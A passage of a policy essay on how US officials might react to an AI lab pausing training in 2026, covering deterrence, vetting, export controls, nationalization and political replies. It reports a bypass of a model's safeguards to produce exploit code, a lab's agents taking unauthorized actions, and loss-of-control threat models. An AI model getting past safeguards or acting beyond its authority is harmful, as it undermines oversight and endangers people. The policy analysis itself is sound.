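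Critics have disputed almost every step. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and may offer no obvious point at which to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight, would be recognizable. They add that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

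A state also needs to know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable guides, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. A government might attack for nothing if it overestimates its rival, or react too late if it underestimates it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That's a fair defense of their proposal, but the proposal still relies on a balance that bad intelligence could easily upset.

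It's also doubtful that anyone would carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned its credibility, and Mazarr later explained that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are easier, but Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. They also suggest that China could stay competitive by stealing models, which would give it less reason to destroy the labs that make them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether leaders would be willing to attack among its open questions, and notes that states have typically carried out sabotage in wartime.

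Rehman and colleagues also object that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI program as by having it destroyed, so a determined state might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can still push such a state toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. The objection is much weaker against a temporary pause, which sets a state back far less than losing the program.

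Mazarr also disputes the premise, expecting superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the others. According to Mazarr, neither government currently seems to think in terms of a sudden defeat. Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while the United States protects its infrastructure and keeps investing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also recommends resilience without restricting the pace of AI. So people who take the risk of war seriously don't necessarily want anyone to slow down. For American officials, fear of sabotage is probably the weakest of these reasons to welcome a pause by one lab.

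### Voluntary vetting before release

The administration's actions in June 2026 are better evidence of how officials behave than any of these arguments. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on examining the most capable models before release. He was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS News, 2026) attributes the delay to his concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead.

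The vetting process starts with classified tests of hacking ability, which the NSA will run, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Officials decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which the government helps choose. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points to a clause that bars officials from using any of this to create a mandatory license or permit.

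The NSA therefore gets early access to a model if the company agrees, but it has no veto. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests the framework could become the basis for more substantial oversight. So far the administration has mostly kept to voluntary arrangements, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that companies signed in September.

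Trump wanted the government to see new models first because he was worried about hacking, but he was also worried enough about competitiveness to postpone the order and sign a narrower one. A lab that paused would face both concerns from the same White House.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Ten days later the government acted without waiting for a lab to volunteer. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable's restrictions, to trusted partners. Officials had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

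On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, according to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

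In the letter, Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The trigger seems to have been a report from Amazon researchers who found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

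Anthropic disagreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the technique was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. No developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such tricks, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the lack of a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

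Outside experts had doubts too. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One expert said the Commerce Department had never used that power before. Others told Reuters that it might not apply, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

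On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had by then added a safeguard against the technique in Amazon's report. Thomas and colleagues report that Anthropic also gave designated government partners expanded early access to both models, and agreed to work with officials on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

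This episode is the clearest evidence that Washington will stop an American model, but Lutnick's order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access as a side effect. It is also unclear how involved the security agencies were in the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

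Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may also have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and officials might have been more patient with another lab. But hostility toward Anthropic can't be the whole explanation, because the request to stagger GPT-5.6 came in the same month and OpenAI wasn't on the blacklist. OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

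### Why stopping a model differs from accepting a lab's pause

A government that is willing to hold back a model may still resent a company that pauses without being asked. When Lutnick imposed the controls, he decided when they began and what Anthropic had to do to end them. A company that pauses makes those decisions itself, and officials may feel that a private firm is settling a question of national security. The Pentagon had a similar complaint when it blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials wanted the final say in both disputes, even though they wanted more caution from Anthropic in the dispute over the controls and less in the one over military use.

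Limits on release or foreign access also set a country back much less in a race than a halt in training does. The government can still arrange to use the restricted model, and the developer can go on to build the next one. Chinese labs can't distill a model they can't access. Someone who cared only about beating China could therefore support these limits. Miller reports that Lutnick presented even the review that ended the controls as support for American leadership in AI.

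The events of June therefore fit both the race view and the security view. We would learn more if officials asked a lab to stop a training run, or praised a pause that left the government without a better model. Neither the vetting order nor the export controls limited training.

How much a pause in training would help depends on the danger that officials have in mind.

| Danger | Most direct remedy | What one lab's training pause adds |
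|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Better security at every leading lab | Time to protect the next model before it exists |
| Hacking by users | Limits on release, and repairs to vulnerable software | Little against models that already exist |
| Loss of control | Stopping the system, or not training a more capable one | A lot, if the danger is in that lab's models |
| Sabotage by a rival | Limits on all leading labs that the rival can verify | Little while other American labs continue |

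Loss of control is the strongest reason to stop training, because an agent can escape or attack someone before its developer releases anything. But the tests in the vetting order assess hacking ability, and Lutnick's stated worry was foreign military intelligence. A lab that stopped because it couldn't control its own agents would be asking officials to recognize a danger that neither measure was designed to address.

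## The view that a private pause would hasten a government-run project

If a lab pauses, officials could decide that the work is too important to leave to companies that might stop, and have the state do it instead. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would then continue developing more capable AI, and they may care less than the lab did about the safety concerns that made it pause.

The people who forecast or proposed a government-run project in 2024 weren't thinking about pauses. The best-known forecast is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the trigger might be a frightening demonstration,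 such as an AI hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, according to MeriTalk. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the commission wanted to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and funding, so the proposal is closer to a very large purchasing program than to a secret weapons laboratory. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy.

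These sources give other reasons for a state project, so the claim that a pause would hasten one is an inference from them. It assumes that officials would still want AGI after hearing why the labs stopped, and that the state could get the people, chips and money to build it.

### Forms of state control

People use "nationalization" for many arrangements, and most of them leave the company in private hands. These are the main forms, from the mildest to the most drastic:

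| Form | Main legal power | Staff and chips | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with conditions | Ordinary purchasing law | Both stay with the company | Contract payments |
| Compelled production | Title I of the Defense Production Act | Both stay with the company, which has to serve the government first | Payment for what the government orders |
| Public-private consortium | Title VII of the same act, and probably a new law | A few hundred core researchers at a secure site, with pooled chips | Perhaps $100 billion a year or more |
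| Full nationalization | An act of Congress and the power to take private property | The state owns the chips, but staff can leave | Compensation for the owners, plus running costs |

Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government needs no new powers to sign such contracts, and it can attach conditions on security and staff vetting. But the company has to agree, so the government can't use a contract to restart a lab that is determined to stay paused.

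The Defense Production Act is more forceful. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's subsequent analysis, describes two powers in Title I. The first moves the government to the front of the queue for an existing product, and agencies use it regularly. The second lets the president decide how companies allocate goods and services and make them accept contracts, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

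The government could probably demand priority access to a model that a paused lab already sells. Forcing the lab to train the next one would be harder, because a model that doesn't exist yet looks like a new product, and a company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein raises this difficulty about forcing a lab to retrain a model without its safeguards, and it seems at least as serious for a model that the lab has decided not to train at all. The government could respond that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. According to another analysis in Lawfare, it is doubtful that the act offers a clear basis even for compulsory vetting of models, which is a much smaller demand.

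A threat to use the Defense Production Act may work without a court victory, though, because a company that defies a valid order risks criminal penalties. The act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it again, but the administration was still announcing new uses of the act's funding in October, to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production*.

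A consortium could start from Title VII, a less familiar part of the act that allows companies in an industry to make voluntary agreements in preparation for a crisis, according to a Mercatus Center summary. The president first has to find that conditions may threaten national defense. Trump made a finding in those words on June 11, 2026, for munitions and supply chains (The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act*), so the administration knows how to take this step. Anything permanent would probably need Congress. LawAI concluded in 2024 that even a robust system for licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation, and merging the leading labs would go much further.

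Money is probably not the main obstacle. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US economic output, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. An estimate on a podcast hosted by Reed (2026) put an AGI project by a group of allied democracies, without the United States, at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. Aschenbrenner expects a far higher cost, in the trillions, but even $100 billion a year would need a large appropriation from Congress.

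Full nationalization would require the US government to take over the companies themselves. The Constitution lets it take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* says that taking over an AI lab could plausibly count as public use, but that this argument is untested. It also predicts that valuing the companies would be extremely complex. A president who acted without Congress would risk having the courts block the takeover. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

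### What the Genesis Mission is

The Genesis Mission can sound like the start of a government-run AI project. In the executive order that launched it on November 24, 2025, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, train models for scientific work, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The fields he listed included nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

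The order doesn't make AGI a goal or give the state control of any frontier lab. It provides no funding, so the department depends on what Congress appropriates. The department also relies on private labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 24 organizations that signed agreements in December 2025 to take part in the mission. If these labs stopped work on better models, the mission would have to use existing ones.

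It could still make a later AGI project easier, because the Energy Department already has secure sites, staff with security clearances and long experience of running large computers. But its machines are much smaller than the clusters companies use to train frontier models, and its scientists have not built such models. To go further, the department would need the labs' people and chips.

### Proposals from 2026 to own or direct the labs

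On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that such a partnership "would be a beautiful thing". *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had privately pitched government ownership to officials well before that. By one estimate in the article, the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

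That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a public fund of roughly $7 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026), and each American would get more than $1,000 a year. The government would also have a controlling share and board seats, so it could block decisions that harm the public (Gizmodo).

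Other proposals had different motives. In August, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) suggested turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they failed financially. In October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. These writers want the public to share in the profits or to take power from a few rich people, and neither aim depends on a lab having paused.

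Opposition also came from the right. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up the merging of companies and government, and that beating China would be no victory if America ended up with Chinese-style social control. Adam Thierer argued against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that a government with shares in an AI company would have financial and political reasons to want the company to succeed while also regulating it and deciding whose models agencies buy.

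That conflict of interest could affect how a government responds to a pause. A government with a controlling stake could overrule a pause through the board, without emergency powers. It could also force a reluctant company to pause, which is roughly why Sanders wants the board seats. If it owned shares in only one lab, it might welcome a pause by the others. Ownership would therefore make the government's response more powerful, but we can't tell from ownership alone whether it would support or oppose a pause.

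### The case for a single state project

Much of the case is about security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, though it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its weights. He thinks adequate protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical defense of the data centers, much of which only a government can provide.

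He also objects to letting a chief executive command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world. Courts, legislatures and soldiers who can refuse illegal orders help restrain governments, while private labs have much less to restrain them. He notes that the labs' special governance structures failed the first time anyone tested them.

A single project might also find it easier to slow down. It couldn't lose customers to an American rival, and nobody would have to negotiate a joint pause among competing companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that pooling chips could speed up the American effort and lengthen its lead over China, which would leave more time for a pause when one mattered most.

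But if a single national project paused, the country would have no second lab to carry on, so it would lose as much time as the pause lasted. Forethought also suspects that a government that had merged the labs to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at the crucial time. Centralization might therefore replace commercial pressure with political pressure, which wouldn't obviously be weaker.

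### The case against one

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race and argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Then:

- China would have reason to steal the technology or attack the project before completion, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue.
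- Losing control would be catastrophic, because the system could by assumption defeat the armed forces of a great power. An advantage this sudden also implies very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. They would have obtained it quickly and in secret, without public consent.

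They also find that security poses a dilemma, because the better a project resists theft, the more reason China has to attack it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

This argument depends on the assumption that AI could provide a sudden, decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually, a state project is less likely to provoke an attack, but there is also less reason to build one. So officials can't easily use the urgency of the race to justify a project while ignoring its dangers.

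Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that both hold back, but would race if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, one side gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Their table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, but their argument needs it to go to the side that races, so this looks like a slip.) If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state does better to hold back when

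$$10q > 2q + (1 - q)$$

which means when *q* is above one in nine. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how little trust it takes if racing is as dangerous as Katzke and Futerman believe. An openly announced American AGI project would push China's estimate of *q* toward zero. A private pause might raise it a little, but only if Beijing didn't expect the US government to take over.

As a remedy, they propose an agreement that each side can verify. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. That's doubtful now that companies train the most capable models as commercial products, in the same data centers that serve their customers.

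Forethought more tentatively guesses that centralization would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. It says that it could easily be wrong, but that nobody should be very confident of the opposite. With several projects, other companies have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and competition gives the rest of the world access to good models. Merging the projects would remove both checks, and the merged project would be closer to the president.

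The paper finds the effect on theft unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more attractive target, and China might attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead require strong security at several labs, which would bring some of the benefit of centralization without merging them.

### Would a pause be the trigger?

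The order of events in 2026 suggests that concerns other than a pause lead the state to step in first. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came in February, and the vetting order, the export controls on Anthropic, Trump's remarks about ownership and Sanders's bill all came in June. OpenAI's first pause began in July. Officials and politicians were therefore seeking more control while the labs were still working at full speed, because they were concerned about hacking, foreign access, jobs, profits and limits on military use.

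No comparable step toward a state project followed the pauses. OpenAI stopped twice. *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training and evaluations around the start of September after its agents took unauthorized actions. Later that month, the White House accepted voluntary commitments. This is fairly weak evidence, because the pauses were short and partial and other American labs kept working. Anthropic's longer delay, which Lotz reported on November 30, is too recent to count as evidence.

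Aschenbrenner's forecast also supports the claim less than it seems to. If a state project is inevitable, as he says, a pause can do little to make it more likely. If the chance of one by the end of 2028 were 80% without a pause, a pause could add at most 20 percentage points. The pause might still bring the project forward, but Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier start would be better because it would leave more time for security and planning.

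The forecast has had mixed success so far. The frightening demonstrations arrived roughly when he expected, with models that hack real companies. By early December 2026 the labs hadn't merged and Congress hadn't funded a project, though his forecast runs until 2028. Forethought gives reasons to doubt that he'll be right even then. The government can be heavily involved through contracts and partnerships without centralizing AI development. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

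Governments can also take years to start such projects. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the US government took from 1939, when Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, until December 1941 to begin a full-scale atomic bomb effort. Even if officials now moved several times faster, a four-week pause would end before they had chosen a site. A government project is a plausible response to a long pause by every leading lab, but a much less plausible response to a short pause by one company.

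A pause could still matter in two ways. First, a lab that stops because its model is too dangerous signals to defense officials that the technology is very powerful, which might persuade them to take charge of it. But the lab would send the same signal if it announced what the model could do and kept working. Second, a pause is in effect a refusal to supply the government with a more advanced model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that disputes over military use make nationalization plausible, because a state is unlikely to let a supplier refuse it something indispensable. A company that won't build its next model refuses the state more than a company that limits how customers may use its current one.

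Whether officials would override that veto depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally bad. An official who accepts these numbers would keep going, and would want the state to take over if the private labs stopped. But if the labs' reasons for stopping persuaded the same official that the risk of losing control was 30%, the official should want the state to hold back too. The argument that a pause leads to a state project therefore applies mainly to officials who believe the labs about how powerful the technology is but not about how dangerous it is.

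### What the state would want from a paused lab

A paused lab's assets are less useful to a government than they look, for reasons a former technical worker at a frontier lab explains in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard). The lab might seem a natural place to start if the government did step in, because its weights already exist, its researchers know how to build the next model, and some of its chips may be free.

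Model weights are the easiest to take but lose their value quickly. jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter, and possibly behind what skilled hobbyists can run at home within a year. Another developer could put a working data center to use within weeks, while new chips can take months or years to arrive. Researchers are the most valuable and the hardest to get, because much of what they know isn't written down, nobody can make them stay or do their best work, and many are rich enough to quit. Recruiting from a paused lab would be especially hard, since some of its staff would have supported the pause.

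This could change as labs automate more of their own research and depend less on people who can leave. jhallard suggests that a lab run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier for the government to control than one that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers. If the government seized such a lab's models and chips, it would also gain most of the lab's research ability.

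For now, the government would do better to work with a willing company than an unwilling one. It could give a lagging lab more money, chips and permits without a court fight, although jhallard warns that a state-backed champion may slow down once its competitors give up. The government has favored a second group over a reluctant one before, when it founded the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952 amid complaints about the pace at Los Alamos. As long as one capable American lab wants to continue, officials who dislike a pause will probably find it easier to support that lab than to build or seize one. If the government took anything from the paused lab, it would most likely be priority access to a model the lab already has, particularly if the lab has been withholding one better than anyone else can offer.

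## Whether officials read calls to slow down as a warning or as lost ground

The three views first differ on whether officials believe a lab that says its technology is becoming dangerous. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American labs gave this warning within a day of each other, and the president and other officials replied. The labs were then asking for help with a general slowdown, so the replies are only indirect evidence of how officials would treat a pause by one company. Two actual halts, in September and November, provide more direct evidence, but much less of it.

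### What the labs asked for

Employees at AI labs made the first appeal. Stanciuc reports that 1,134 of them signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development. This seems to be an early count of the petition that later passed 1,200 signatures. In early September, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, echoed the claim, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. On September 10, Trump dismissed fears of extinction.

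Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* two days later and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he wrote, even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

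He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each lab with roughly the access of an employee. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination would need government support, because competition law may forbid it.
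3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and that step doesn't slow anyone down by itself. Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver for the second step.

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with him the same day, and Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, and that he would need the government's help with international coordination. He later said that by pacing he didn't mean stopping.

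Officials had to respond to a proposal that would slow all the American labs together. The argument that slowing down means losing ground to China is strongest in that case, because no other American lab would keep going. An official could reject the proposal without objecting to a pause by one lab.

### How officials replied

On September 13, Trump answered calls for an AI slowdown by saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to Duster's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

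The next day he went much further. In a series of posts, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China. But in the same posts, ABC News reports, he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was probably referring to the June export controls, and taking credit for that is hard to reconcile with his claim that the danger is imaginary.

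Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN on September 13 that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us". He said the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, and that he wanted companies to lead in making AI safer.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, answered quite differently. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that he didn't know what they had seen in their labs, but would support their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a further passage in which Sacks warned that asking for regulation in return would look like blackmail. He said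 the labs would earn goodwill for later talks if they slowed down without asking for it. If they didn't slow down, he would conclude that they wanted rules that favored themselves, or that the whole campaign was "an election-season psyop".

Vice President Vance took a similar line that week. He said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop, and shouldn't come to the government asking for regulation. Two Republicans in close Senate races were more receptive to the warnings. Senator Susan Collins wanted a balance between AI's promise and its risks, and Mike Rogers said that "we must slow down development of AI".

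These replies fit three readings, with some overlap:

| Who | Position | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Winning at AI decides everything, and limits help China | Lost ground |
| Johnson | A moratorium or a hasty law would let China overtake, and companies should lead on safety | Lost ground if government sets the limits |
| Sacks | A lab that is frightened should slow down without asking for anything | The company's own business |
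| Vance | A company that is building something monstrous should stop | The company's own business |
| Collins | Policy should take account of both promise and risk | Partly a warning |
| Rogers | Development must slow down | A real warning |

Trump and Vance were the only people in the table who could direct federal agencies, and neither accepted the request. Rogers, who went furthest in accepting the warning, held no federal office.

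Trump and Sacks also gave conflicting accounts of why the labs were asking. Trump wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Sacks thought they had selfish motives, such as concern about lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that on September 16 he suggested Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Trump used his point only to question the labs' business sense. But if he was right that regulation would bankrupt them, that's a reason to take them more seriously, since people don't usually ask for rules that would ruin them unless they are worried.

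### Why indifference is possible, and what it would mean for a pausing lab

The race view predicts that officials will resent a pause, and the security view predicts that some will welcome it, but Sacks did neither. If officials generally thought as he does, a pausing lab would have little to fear from the government, because officials would see no need to punish the pause or make up for it.

A lab that wanted to slow down wouldn't get any help. Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the labs to "agree not to build it", but he didn't offer the waiver that might make such an agreement legal. Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on the security risks of foreign investment, describes the labs' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.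 A lab that is free to slow down still lacks that assurance.

Sacks wants product liability, not a system of government approvals, to discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, so liability works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose that a delay would lower the chance of a $3 trillion disaster by one percentage point and would cost a $1 trillion company $20 billion. The delay would prevent $30 billion of expected damage, but the company could be made to pay only a third of that, so it would save $10 billion and lose money by waiting. (The numbers are invented, and rivals would gain some of what the company lost.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes a passage from Amodei's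 second essay arguing that AI needs regulation in addition to liability.

Sacks also risked nothing by being indifferent in September, because he was writing from an advisory post about a slowdown that hadn't happened. He might well change his mind if a lab stopped for a year and a Chinese model took the lead. He isn't indifferent to slowdowns that the government imposes, since he was reportedly among those whose calls led Trump to postpone the vetting order in May.

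### What the White House did next

Trump partly changed course within two weeks. During Xi's state visit in late September, the two governments agreed to share information on AI dangers, and Amodei later praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China.

On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that independent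 auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to keep their tools from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.

The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so it leaves room for something stricter. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The Accord is closer to Sacks's position than to Amodei's, because it relies on each company to control itself and doesn't call for any of them to slow down.

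OpenAI's second halt was still in force on the day of the signing. According to Reuters, training resumed on October 1, although the company didn't announce the restart until October 23. Training restarted six days after OpenAI announced the halt, but the stoppage was somewhat longer because, Kahn reports, the company had already stopped running its most capable models by the time of that announcement. Around the same time, OpenAI also dropped a planned release, according to the Otago Daily Times headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

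Trump praised self-policing in front of reporters, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, beside him, while the company wasn't training its most advanced models. Neither Basu nor The Straits Times reports any complaint from him about the halt. This is probably the closest thing to a presidential reaction to a pause in progress, and it doesn't fit the view that officials see slowing down as lost ground. But the evidence is weak. Nobody connected the praise to the halt, and OpenAI was better placed than most companies to get a friendly reception, because in 2025 Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

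On October 4 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Putting an intelligence chief in charge gives some support to the view that security agencies will have a say. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

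The task force then set deadlines for the Accord. On December 3 the White House said the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

By early December the government had taken up parts of Amodei's plan, without crediting him:

| Step in the September essay | What officials had done by early December |
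|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every lab | Voluntary promises of outside audits, with a deadline for hiring the auditors |
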